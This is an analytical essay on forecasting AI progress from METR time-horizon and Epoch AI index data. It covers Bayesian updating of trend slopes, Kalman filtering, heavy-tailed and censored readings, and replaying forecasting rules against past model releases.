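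Subtracting this effect from METR's 1.9 leaves about 1.4. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord reached the same figure by allowing for a one-off jump from the larger training run behind Mythos. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. He may be right about METR's reasons, but outsiders can't examine the redacted ones, so his reply doesn't help them choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

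The same arithmetic is also evidence against a step alone. To produce a ratio of 1.9, the step would have to be almost 11 points, nearly twice what Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview. The apparent speed-up from a single step also fades as later models are added, because they improve at the old rate. A step of 5.8 points would produce a ratio of 1.5 after one year but only 1.3 after two. If the change were only a step, adding the latest models should have left METR's estimate about the same or slightly lower, but it rose.

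The ratio of 1.63 that dprkay found with a jump at Mythos points the same way, and it rises to 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. Leaving out the Mythos models gave a line of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the Mythos line, so Mythos can't be the only source of the speed-up. dprkay points out that the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line if it stayed that steep, and that the smaller models may be catching up by learning from the larger one. dprkay also warned that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

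Commentators disagree about whether the public scores show the acceleration. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, holds that it appears only when the internal models are included. But in a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote that Anthropic's trend also breaks in late 2025 on Epoch AI's ordinary index, with a slope about twice as steep afterwards. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding and came away convinced. A step followed by the unchanged old slope now seems the least likely of the main accounts. A step plus a slope 1.4 to 1.7 times the old one explains the scores about as well as METR's single change of slope, and would considerably change a forecast for 2028.

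### Epoch AI's break in 2024

Epoch AI had already found a break of almost the same size for the whole industry. The best available score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, so the rate increased by roughly 90%. Epoch's result is stronger evidence of a lasting change than METR's result for Anthropic, mainly because so many models have been released since. If models are released at a constant rate, the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the window to the power 1.5, so the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026 give a standard error less than half that of a single year.

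The break's existence is more certain than its date or size. The estimated date, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers a likely cause. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in METR's time horizons, but it was 40% and came in October 2024. The earlier slope is uncertain too, because Epoch AI advises caution with its scores from before 2023. If the old rate was 10 points a year, the increase was 50% rather than 90%.

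The index can show a change of pace sooner than time horizons can. Epoch AI gives o1 a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7 and o1-mini one of 133.0 to 138.0, or standard deviations of about 0.9 and 1.5 points. At 14 points a year, those errors equal three to six weeks of progress. For a time horizon, an error of 0.5 doublings equals two months of progress at three doublings a year. If the pace doubles, the new trend moves another month ahead of the old one every month, so its lead exceeds the index's error before it exceeds the time horizon's. Neither error estimate includes model-to-model scatter or doubts about the scale.

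The frontier's slope can rise even if no company speeds up, when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one. nostalgebraist found that the 2024 break came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope doubled similarly. On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. The later break might come from the same change in training methods, which Anthropic adopted a year after OpenAI.

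This fits METR's caveat about a slow baseline. It also fits a comparison Rodriguez describes, in which Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones. METR said that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models might have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Epoch AI's figures for the first half of 2026 show no second break at the frontier. The rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 was 15 points a year, the same as the rate after April 2024. That doesn't contradict METR's results, because the newest models in them came later and remain unreleased. But nostalgebraist believes that Anthropic now sets the frontier. If Anthropic keeps its lead and continues to improve faster, the frontier must speed up too. If the frontier's rate rose from 14 points a year to 20, it would be 2.5 points above the old trend after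 five months, about twice the error in a typical score. Public releases in the first half of 2027 should therefore begin to show whether Anthropic's faster growth has sped up the frontier.

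## Updating the trend's parameters by Bayes' rule

Forecasters usually can't wait for several more releases before they give a doubling time, so they need to decide how much each new reading should change their estimate. Bayes' rule gives that amount once they state how sure they were of the old trend and how much they trust the new reading.

### The three steps

The forecaster first writes down a prior for the trend:

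y = m + b · (x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average release date of the old models, m is the height of the trend on that date and b is its slope. The prior gives m and b each a central value and a variance (the square of a standard deviation), written V_level for m and V_slope for b. We use the average date because an error in the slope of a line fitted to the old models doesn't affect its height on that date, so the errors in m and b are independent.

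Next comes the prediction for a new model released Δ years after the average date. Its centre is m + b · Δ. The reading can differ from it because the level was wrong, because the slope was wrong, or because of noise, which combines measurement error and model-to-model scatter. The variances of independent errors add up:

variance of the surprise = V_level + Δ² · V_slope + V_noise

Finally, the forecaster compares the reading with the prediction. If all the distributions are normal, learning one quantity moves the best estimate of another by their covariance, divided by the variance of the quantity learned, times the surprise. The surprise contains Δ times the error in the slope, so its covariance with the slope is Δ · V_slope. The gain is therefore

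gain = Δ · V_slope / (V_level + Δ² · V_slope + V_noise)

The level changes by V_level divided by the same sum. The slope's gain is close to zero if the forecaster was already sure of the slope or the reading is very noisy, and exactly zero if the model was released on the average date.

### Opus 4.6 with a prior

The line through the four 2025 models rises by 3.03 doublings a year, and Claude Opus 4.6 came 0.61 years after their average release date. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster's standard deviation is 0.4 doublings a year for the slope and 0.3 doublings for the level. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies a measurement error of 0.95 doublings. For simplicity, this example leaves out model-to-model scatter.

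The variance of the surprise is 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.90 = 1.05, so the gain is 0.61 × 0.16 / 1.05, or 0.09 doublings a year per doubling of surprise. The surprise was 0.41 doublings, so the slope rises by 0.04 to 3.07 doublings a year, and the doubling time falls from 120 days to 119. A least-squares refit shortened it to 109 days.

Noise makes up 86% of the variance, so Bayes' rule moves the line only 14% of the way to the reading, whereas the refit moved it 58%. The forecast date for a 167-hour horizon moves about two weeks earlier, to mid-June 2027, while the refit moved it to April. The forecaster also learns very little about the slope, whose standard deviation falls only from 0.40 to 0.39.

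With a standard deviation of 1.0 for the slope instead of 0.4, the gain rises to 0.45 and the doubling time falls to about 114 days.

### Refitting as a special case

A refit seems to use no prior, but Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the forecaster starts with a flat prior, which treats every level and slope as equally plausible, and trusts every reading equally. Let each of n old readings have a noise variance of σ². After those readings, the level has a variance of σ²/n and the slope one of σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances from the average date. Putting these into the formula for the gain, σ² cancels out:

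gain = Δ / (Sxx · (1 + 1/n) + Δ²)

For the four 2025 models, Sxx is 0.334 in squared years, and the gain is 0.77, the same as in the least-squares calculation.

The scatter of the four models around their line suggests a σ of 0.34 doublings, so the refit is equivalent to the first row of this table.

| Assumptions | Slope SD | Level SD | Noise SD | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
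| Refit | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 109 days |
| Refit's prior, METR's error | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 117 days |
| Illustrative prior, refit's noise | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 115 days |
| Illustrative prior, METR's error | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 119 days |
| Wide prior, METR's error | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 114 days |

Someone who refits therefore makes two unstated choices. They let four models determine how sure they are of the old slope, and they treat the Opus 4.6 reading as almost three times as precise as METR's interval suggests. Correcting only the assumed noise undoes eight days of the refit's 11-day change. Weighted least squares, which gave 115 days, keeps the flat prior but gives each reading its own error.

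Two forecasters who disagree about how much Opus 4.6 should change the trend therefore need to compare their priors and their estimates of the noise, rather than debate whether to refit.

### What counts as noise

V_noise is the sum of two variances, one for measurement error and one for scatter. Leaving out scatter makes little difference for Opus 4.6, because scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings would raise the total standard deviation only from 0.95 to 1.00. For a model whose measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the same scatter would double V_noise and cut the gain from 0.41 to 0.30. Better METR tasks would reduce measurement error but not scatter, so scatter would still limit how much we can learn from a single release.

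V_noise should exclude errors that the new reading shares with the old ones. An easy set of tasks, for example, raises every model's horizon and the old line with it, so it doesn't contribute to the surprise. If the measurement error of 0.95 included a shared part of 0.5, the unshared part would be 0.81, and the gain would be 0.12 instead of 0.09. The same applies to most errors in the human times, which mainly shift the trend's level.

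A joint model of tasks and AI models accounts for shared errors automatically, because it estimates each task's difficulty once for all the models. In its March note, METR (2026) called a fully Bayesian model a reasonable change, but too large to make there. Two analysts had separately built Bayesian models of METR's data. Jonas Moss's model put recent 80% horizons at about a tenth of METR's figures. The other, by Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote the March note, gave 80% horizons about twice METR's on the older task suite.

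Barry guesses that the reason is how Moss estimated the variation in difficulty between tasks of equal length. Moss used all the tasks, including those whose human times are only researchers' estimates, and errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty. Barry used only tasks that people had completed. Both analyses follow Bayes' rule, so following it does not guarantee a sound result.

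### Where a prior can come from

Older trends are the most obvious source. The table lists slopes converted from METR's January 2026 doubling times and from the doubling time of Moss's straight-line fit in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Each standard deviation comes from the 95% interval in doublings a year.

| Trend | Doubling time | Slope (doublings a year) | Standard deviation |
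|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, TH1 | 196 days | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| Since 2023, TH1 | 165 days | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 2.8 | 0.29 |
| Moss, TH1.1 | 4.3 months | 2.8 | 0.23 |

The oldest trend has the smallest standard deviation, but it isn't necessarily the best prior, because each interval assumes a constant slope throughout its window. The slopes differ between windows by far more than the intervals allow, and METR's line since 2024 is steeper still, at 4.1 doublings a year. A prior for the coming year should reflect these differences, with a standard deviation closer to 1 than to 0.2. The longer trends also include the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a doubling was a smaller gain than it is today.

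A forecaster can also base the prior on other benchmarks. A regression of time horizons on Epoch AI's index converts the index's points per year into doublings per year, and the prior's variance has to include the error of that conversion. If the index already includes scores for the new model, the forecaster should fit the index's trend to the earlier models only and treat the new model's score as a second measurement of that model's capability.

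A prior can also start from inputs such as computing power, staff and training methods. *METR time horizons* did this when it predicted a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing. Such a prior needs few recent horizons, although estimating how much a given input increases capability still requires past horizons. It can also leave out a cause of faster progress. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a prior based on computing power alone would have predicted no acceleration.

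The main danger with any prior is counting the same data twice. METR's line since 2023 already includes the four 2025 models. Someone who uses that line as a prior and updates it on those models will be too confident, with a standard deviation of 0.26 instead of 0.29. Combining METR's two suites is worse, because they share most of their models and many of their tasks. Treating the TH1 and TH1.1 slopes as independent gives a standard deviation of 0.20, but it would be 0.27 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

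A less obvious form of double counting happens when a forecaster sees a high reading, decides that the old prior was too narrow, widens it and then updates on the same reading. The reading then affects the posterior twice, through the wider prior and through the update. Writing the prior down before the model's release prevents this.

### A slope that drifts

The calculation so far assumes that the true slope never changes. Each reading therefore makes the forecaster more certain of the slope, and after enough releases no single reading moves the estimate much. That is right if the pace is constant, but if the pace changes, a model from 2023 is evidence about the pace in 2023, so recent models deserve more weight.

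A local linear trend allows for this by letting the slope change by a small random amount between releases. The size of these changes is set by q, the variance that the slope gains per year. The Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers developed for tracking moving objects, then applies Bayes' rule one release at a time. It keeps three numbers besides the estimates themselves: the variance of the current level, P_L, the variance of the current slope, P_S, and the covariance between the two, C. Over a gap of d years they grow to

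new P_L = P_L + 2d · C + d² · P_S + q · d³/3

new C = C + d · P_S + q · d²/2

new P_S = P_S + q · d

The new reading changes the slope by C/(P_L + V_noise) times the surprise, and the level by P_L/(P_L + V_noise) times the surprise. The slope's variance falls by C²/(P_L + V_noise), while P_L and C are both multiplied by V_noise/(P_L + V_noise). The process repeats at the next release. If q is zero and the filter starts at the average date, a single round gives the same gain as before.

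To see the difference, suppose the true pace jumps from three doublings a year to six, developers release a model every three months, and each reading is as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6. The first three columns of figures show the average estimate of the slope. The last column shows the typical random error in the estimate after a year if the pace had not changed.

| Forecaster's assumption | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Error if nothing changed |
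|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slope, prior SD 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.14 |
| Constant slope, prior SD 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 0.43 |
| Drifting slope, prior SD 0.4, q = 1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 0.41 |

After a year, the forecaster with the tight prior still estimates a doubling time of 101 days, when the true figure is 61. The estimate from the model with a drifting slope catches up faster and slightly overshoots. After four releases, that model's slope estimate rises by 0.38 doublings a year for each doubling added to the newest reading, 0.19 for the one before, 0.06 for the one before that, and almost nothing for the oldest.

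In the first year, a wide prior works about as well as letting the slope drift, but the advantage of drift grows with time. After five years of steady growth, someone who assumes a constant slope would be so sure of it that a later jump would barely change their estimate. With these settings, the filter's standard deviation for the slope levels off at about 0.9 doublings a year, so its estimate stays vague. Around a slope of three doublings a year, one standard deviation either way covers doubling times from 94 to 174 days.

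q is hard to estimate from the data because the pace has changed only a few times since measurements began. The drift also need not average zero. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration comes from using AI in its own research. If that is right, better models speed up the work on their successors, and the slope is more likely to rise than to fall. An expected slowdown in reinforcement learning would tend to lower the slope.

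### Extreme readings

With normal errors, a reading twice as far from the prediction moves the trend twice as much, however extreme it is. Heavy-tailed errors, usually modelled with Student's t distribution, avoid this. The t distribution looks like a normal curve in the middle but puts more probability far from the centre. With four degrees of freedom (the number that sets how heavy the tails are), an error of more than four times the scale has a chance of about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 16,000 for a normal curve. An extreme reading is then more plausibly a bad measurement than a sign that the whole trend was wrong.

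The next table applies both of them to Opus 4.6, using the illustrative prior and a scale of 0.95. The highest figure, 270 hours, comes from the most generous scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Reading for Opus 4.6 | Surprise (doublings) | Doubling time, normal errors | Doubling time, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.41 | 119 days | 119 days |
| 66 hours | 2.87 | 111 days | 116 days |
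| 270 hours | 4.90 | 105 days | 117 days |

Under heavy-tailed errors, a reading of 270 hours moves the trend slightly less than a reading of 66 hours does. This works better than Huber weighting did in the five-model refit, where the line moved to an extreme reading at its end, so that reading kept its full weight. The prior keeps the line from moving to the reading before the reading is down-weighted.

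The protection depends on giving the noise a heavy-tailed distribution. A forecaster who thinks the pace is usually steady but occasionally changes a lot could instead give the slope's drift the heavy tail. An extreme reading would then move the slope more than it would under normal errors. The choice of distribution therefore decides in advance whether an extreme reading is treated as an outlier or a real change. A forecaster who believes that both happen can make both distributions heavy-tailed, but an extreme reading then has two plausible explanations until the next release.

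### Lower bounds

METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because its value is known only to lie beyond a limit. Bayes' rule handles it without difficulty. Instead of the probability of a particular reading, the forecaster uses the probability of any reading above the limit:

P(reading above c) = Φ((prediction − c) / S)

Here c is the base-2 logarithm of the limit, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and S is the standard deviation of the surprise. On average, the trend moves as if METR had reported the mean of the readings the forecaster considered possible above the limit.

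The line through the four 2025 models predicts 12.9 hours for 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. With the illustrative prior and a measurement error of 0.69 doublings, taken from METR's interval, the lower bound of 16 hours changes the slope as much as a measurement of about 23 hours would. It shortens the doubling time from 120 days to 114, whereas a measurement of exactly 16 hours would shorten it to 118. The bound is itself uncertain, since METR's interval starts at 8.5 hours, but the measurement error in S allows for that.

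The 16-hour limit matters more for later models. The same line predicts 64 hours by January 2027, so a model released then and reported as "at least 16 hours" would be consistent with the trend. Treating that report as censored would leave the doubling time at 120 days. Entering it as exactly 16 hours would lengthen the doubling time to about 145 days, a false slowdown caused only by the limits of the task suite.

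Another reason the bound for Mythos Preview is low is that METR tested an early version, which Barry describes as notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched. A forecaster who plots the result at the launch date should expect the launched model's true horizon to be higher still.

### When the prior is too tight

A cautious prior can hide a real acceleration, as in early 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the frontier horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Those percentiles imply a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings and a chance of just under 1% that the horizon would pass 100 hours by then, but in March she guessed that it would.

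Bayes' rule would not have taken her there on METR's measurement alone. Suppose her uncertainty about the trend's level equaled METR's measurement error for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 0.54 doublings, and the rest of her uncertainty was about the slope. Her median forecast implied a time horizon of about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR measured 12. Updating on that difference raises her year-end median from 24 hours to only 28. That update would have been much too small, because GPT-6 Astra was reportedly at about 40 hours by early September, with almost four months of the year left.

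The problem was her prior, not Bayes' rule. She centred it near the trend since 2019, whereas METR's trend since 2024 would have given a forecast of 122 hours. A forecaster who gave some weight to each trend would have had a much wider prior, and so would have updated more on the same measurement.

thezvi gives another case from the debate over METR's assessment of Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Greenblatt's range held 80% of the probability and that both figures describe the same quantity. On a logarithmic scale, the posterior is then centred on 1.27, inside the original range. If the prior had been three times as wide, the posterior would be about 1.5. The prior and the estimate are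 2.7 standard deviations apart, and a gap that large is a reason to doubt one of them rather than to settle for an average that lies close to the prior.

The same check works for model releases. Dividing each surprise by its standard deviation puts them on one scale. For Opus 4.6 with the illustrative prior, the result is 0.4, which is unremarkable. If the prior and the assumed noise are right, these scaled surprises average zero over time. Four in a row, each one standard deviation high, add up to 4. The standard deviation of their sum is only 2, so the prior is probably wrong even though no single reading was unusual. Shared errors in the readings make such runs more common, so the check is most convincing when the surprises come from different tests.

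Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) follows similar reasoning. Its author found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex were well above expectations, but thought this "isn't that much of an update by itself" because some models are bound to be large jumps. When Opus 4.6 also exceeded expectations, the author revised the forecast.

Publishing the result under several priors (a sensitivity analysis) also helps. Moss left this out, expecting the choice of prior to matter little with so much task data. For a single new release, the prior's width matters too much to skip this analysis, though Moss may be right about the slope over the past two years.

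### The AI Futures revision of April 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project changed its estimate of the present doubling time by judgement rather than by formula. Daniel Kokotajlo moved from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5, which raised their slopes from 2.2 doublings a year to 3.0 and 2.7 respectively. They gave three reasons: METR's TH1.1 trend was faster than its TH1 trend, the newly measured models continued the fast trend since 2024, and they had analysed the existing data further.

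Only the new models were new evidence about AI progress, but almost all of the revision came from METR's change of suite. That change had already shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or from 5.4 months to 4.3. The revision was still right if TH1.1 is the better suite, but it corrected an old estimate and does not show that progress had sped up since the previous forecast.

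The less sure the two forecasters had been of a 5.5-month doubling time, the more the new models alone should have moved their estimate. Opus 4.6 was 0.93 doublings above what that rate predicts from the level of the four 2025 models. If the prior standard deviation for the slope is 0.4, Bayes' rule shortens the doubling time to 5.3 months. If it is 1.0, the result is 4.6 months, close to Lifland's figure. The forecasters didn't publish a prior in this form, so outsiders can't tell whether they overreacted.

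They used judgement to account for evidence that the formula doesn't include. They pointed out that coding agents had become far more useful and popular, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Including that figure in the formula would require an estimate of how revenue depends on time horizons.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. One model can justify changing both the slope and the target, but its performance shouldn't be counted in full toward each. If Opus 4.6 was impressive because horizons are growing faster than expected, its performance is weaker evidence that a shorter horizon is enough.

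## Testing an updating rule on past releases

Two forecasters with different priors will react differently to the same result, and neither can show from that result alone that the other is wrong. But a forecaster can test an updating rule on past releases by applying it unchanged to each one in order and checking how well it would have predicted the next model.

### Replaying the record

The replay starts on the day before METR published a model's horizon. The forecaster fits the trend to the readings that were public that day, writes down a prediction with a standard deviation, and compares it with the reading METR then published. The forecaster then repeats these steps for the next model. Epoch AI compared its eight curve shapes in much the same way, and the method works equally well for comparing priors or start dates.

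With e for the surprise in doublings and s for the stated standard deviation, a suitable score is

score = −ln(s) − e² / (2s²)

A higher score is better. The second term penalises misses, and the first penalises very wide ranges, which would otherwise let a forecaster avoid misses. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates* argues for judging the whole range, because a forecast can be useful even if its central value was wrong. If the surprises are independent, the scores can be added across releases. The difference between two rules' totals is then the natural logarithm of the factor by which the record should change the odds between them.

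A forecaster needs the order of the surprises to tell whether a rule reacts too much or too little. After a high reading, a rule that reacts too little still forecasts too low, so another positive surprise tends to follow, whereas one that reacts too much overshoots, so the next surprise tends to be negative. The average product of consecutive surprises is therefore positive if the rule reacts too little, negative if it reacts too much, and near zero if it is a good rule.

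### Figures as first published

A replay has to use the figures that forecasters had at the time. The next table shows two predictions for Claude Opus 4.5 from a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5, one using METR's old figures and the other using the revised figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Figures used | The three older models (minutes) | Doubling time | Prediction for Opus 4.5 | Reading | Surprise (doublings) |
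|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, available in November 2025 | 56, 94, 138 | 135 days | 254 minutes | 289 minutes | +0.19 |
| TH1.1, published in January 2026 | 60, 121, 214 | 95 days | 504 minutes | 320 minutes | −0.66 |

The straight-line rule did well with the figures available when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. On the revised figures, it seems to have adjusted far too much for GPT-5, but nobody could have made the resulting 504-minute forecast at the time, because METR had not yet raised GPT-5's figure from 138 minutes to 214.

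Finding the original figures takes some work because METR logs the date it added each model to its chart but not the model's horizon. Some of the horizons appear in forum posts from the time, such as tdko's post on GPT-5 and *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

Economists have the same difficulty with the output gap, the difference between an economy's actual output and its long-run trend. Central banks need the current gap, so they have to estimate the trend at the end of the data. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) applied eight methods to US output from the 1960s to 1997. It calculated the gap for each quarter twice, first from the figures published by then and again from the figures available in 2000.

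The two estimates typically differed by about as much as the gap itself. For five of the eight methods, they had opposite signs more than 40% of the time. For the bottom of the 1975 recession, a linear trend fitted to the data available at the time put output far below normal, while the same method applied in 2000 put it at roughly normal.

To separate the effect of revised data from the effect of extra data, they also calculated each gap from the 2000 figures while ignoring all later quarters. Revisions mattered, but in most cases less than the later quarters, which changed the trend line itself. In the 2002 journal version, they again attribute most of the problem to unreliable trend estimates at the end of the sample. Adding inflation data didn't help, because the larger models had more parameters to estimate and those estimates were unstable.

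In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden later tested whether the output gap predicts inflation. Many revised estimates of the gap seemed quite useful, but forecasts from the estimates available at the time did considerably worse. A test on revised data would therefore have made the method look better than it was.

METR's revisions are also about as large as the surprises forecasters are trying to interpret. For the seven models whose TH1 and TH1.1 horizons METR lists side by side, the typical (root-mean-square) change between the suites was 0.60 doublings. Opus 4.6 was 0.41 doublings above the four-model line.

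The replay must also leave out choices that depend on hindsight. One of the eight methods allowed US growth to slow after 1973, but Orphanides and van Norden used that break only from 1977, because economists could not reasonably have included it earlier. Similarly, a line that starts in 2024 belongs in a replay only from March 2025, when METR first suggested that the pace had changed.

### Opus 4.6 as a test case

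The four-model line predicted 543 minutes for Opus 4.6. A more cautious forecaster could have started from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and applied the 196-day doubling time since 2019. Opus 4.6 came 73 days later, so this rule gives 320 × 2^(73/196), or 414 minutes.

METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, but both predictions use figures from before the March correction. A strict replay would compare them with METR's original estimate of about 870 minutes. It would also include GPT-5.2, which METR added at 394 minutes on 4 February, the day before Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

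| Rule | Prediction | Surprise against 719 minutes | Surprise against 870 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through four 2025 models | 543 minutes | +0.41 | +0.68 |
| The same line with GPT-5.2 added | 543 minutes | +0.41 | +0.68 |
| From Opus 4.5 at 196 days per doubling | 414 minutes | +0.80 | +1.07 |
| From GPT-5.2 at 196 days per doubling | 480 minutes | +0.58 | +0.86 |

Every prediction was too low, and the slow rule missed by more. But if each prediction has a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings, most of it from METR's measurement error, the corrected reading favours the four-model line over the 414-minute forecast by odds of only 1.2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two rules equally good should now give the four-model line a 55% chance of being the better rule. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 15 independent results as favourable as this one.

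This test also covers only the rules' updates on earlier models. To judge an update on Opus 4.6, a forecaster has to predict a later model's horizon. For GPT-6 Astra's release date in September 2026, the old four-model line gives a horizon of 30 hours, the least-squares refit gives 40, and the Bayesian update with the illustrative prior gives 32. The press account put Astra's horizon at about a working week, which is close to the refit's 40 hours.

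That success is very weak evidence for the refit. Given the uncertainty in both the prediction and the Astra measurement, it favours the refit over the unchanged line by odds of about 1.05 to 1. A rule that reacted three times as strongly could have looked best if Astra had happened to do well on a few more tasks.

### Why many tests count as few

Replaying more past releases helps, though less than you would expect from the number of releases. The next table applies a simple rule that takes the previous record at face value and extends it at a fixed rate. The table covers six consecutive records, using the figures METR first published. The prediction for GPT-5.2 starts from Opus 4.5's TH1.1 figure, which was available by then.

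| Model | First reading (minutes) | Surprise at 7 months per doubling | Surprise at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 110 | −0.14 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 | −0.25 | −0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | +0.81 | +0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 394 | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 | +0.88 | +0.68 |

The typical miss is 0.52 doublings at the slow rate and 0.53 at the fast one, so the two rates were about equally accurate. Most of these models were released within four months of the previous record, so the two rates gave similar predictions, and which one was closer depended on measurement error.

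Longer forecasts distinguish the slow and fast rates better. Starting from o3's 121 minutes on TH1.1, the slow rate predicts 316 minutes for Opus 4.6 ten months later, and the fast rate predicts 647. The first measurement was 870 minutes, so the slow forecast was too low by 1.5 doublings and the fast one by 0.4. But long forecasts overlap. Two one-year forecasts made three months apart share nine months of progress, so a burst of progress in those months makes both too low.

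One-step forecasts depend on each other too. In the table, an error that makes one reading too high raises that model's surprise and lowers the next model's, because the rule starts from the inflated figure. If independent measurement error were the only source of surprises, neighbouring surprises would have a correlation of −0.5. The first four surprises do alternate in sign. A refit instead reuses all the old points each time, so one bad early reading tilts every later forecast.

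All the models also face much the same tasks. This helps in ranking them, as someone who appears to work at METR noted in a reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat*. But it also means that replaying a rule on ten readings from one suite doesn't test how well the rule would work on another.

If neighbouring errors have a correlation r that fades steadily with distance, n forecasts tell us about as much about the average error as

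n · (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. The output-gap revisions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 from one quarter to the next. Over the 128 quarters from 1966 to 1997, that leaves the equivalent of 14 independent observations at the lower figure and fewer than three at the higher one. Orphanides and van Norden used a standard error that allows for correlation over eight quarters. With only a handful of AI releases, such a correction is itself unreliable, and it is safer to simulate releases from a known trend and see how often the replay picks the right rule.

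### The record against caution

The most important past choice was between two doubling times METR published in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gave about seven months as its main estimate. It also said that recent models might be a better guide than pre-2024 ones, and that a fit to the 2024 and 2025 data moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. *METR time horizons* puts the doubling time from that faster fit, which used six models, at three to five months.

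Later data have supported the faster rate, both in METR's January 2026 fits to models since 2024 and in the latest estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months. These fits include some of the original six points, but the forecast from o3 to Opus 4.6 doesn't depend on them, and the faster rate was more accurate there by more than one doubling.

A forecaster would have found it hard to stay with the fast rate throughout. On the figures then available, horizons grew from 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, a doubling time of almost nine months. Five days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, a forecaster who followed only the recent readings would have concluded that even the seven-month trend was too fast.

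Many forecasters were still using something like the old rate in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which respondents predicted the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median predictions were 3.4 hours from AI experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 from the public.

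The experts' answer implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. A doubling every four months would have given an answer of 6.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and nearly as high as the other two medians, with more than seven months left.

Part of this miss came from a delay in measurement, not from the pace of progress. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey opened, but METR had not yet measured it. A forecast of METR's next record should allow for models that have been released but not yet measured.

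Early checks can also reveal only forecasts that were too low, because a record can only rise. A year-end forecast can be proved too low in May, but it can't be proved too high until December. Cotra checked her year-end forecast ten months early, after Opus 4.6, and found it much too conservative. She was right to revise it, but a collection of such early misses would leave out every forecast that was too high.

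Some forecasts have also failed by being too fast. In August 2025, a commenter under tdko's post compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the superexponential curve from *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. Even after the March correction, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 49 minutes, 2.3 doublings below that. Another commenter noted that the scenario required a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August, when the best model scored about 75%.

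The argument resumed after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive reading pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. After many people revised their forecasts, Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have made many of these updates months earlier. He asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph, and worried that some were now updating too far.

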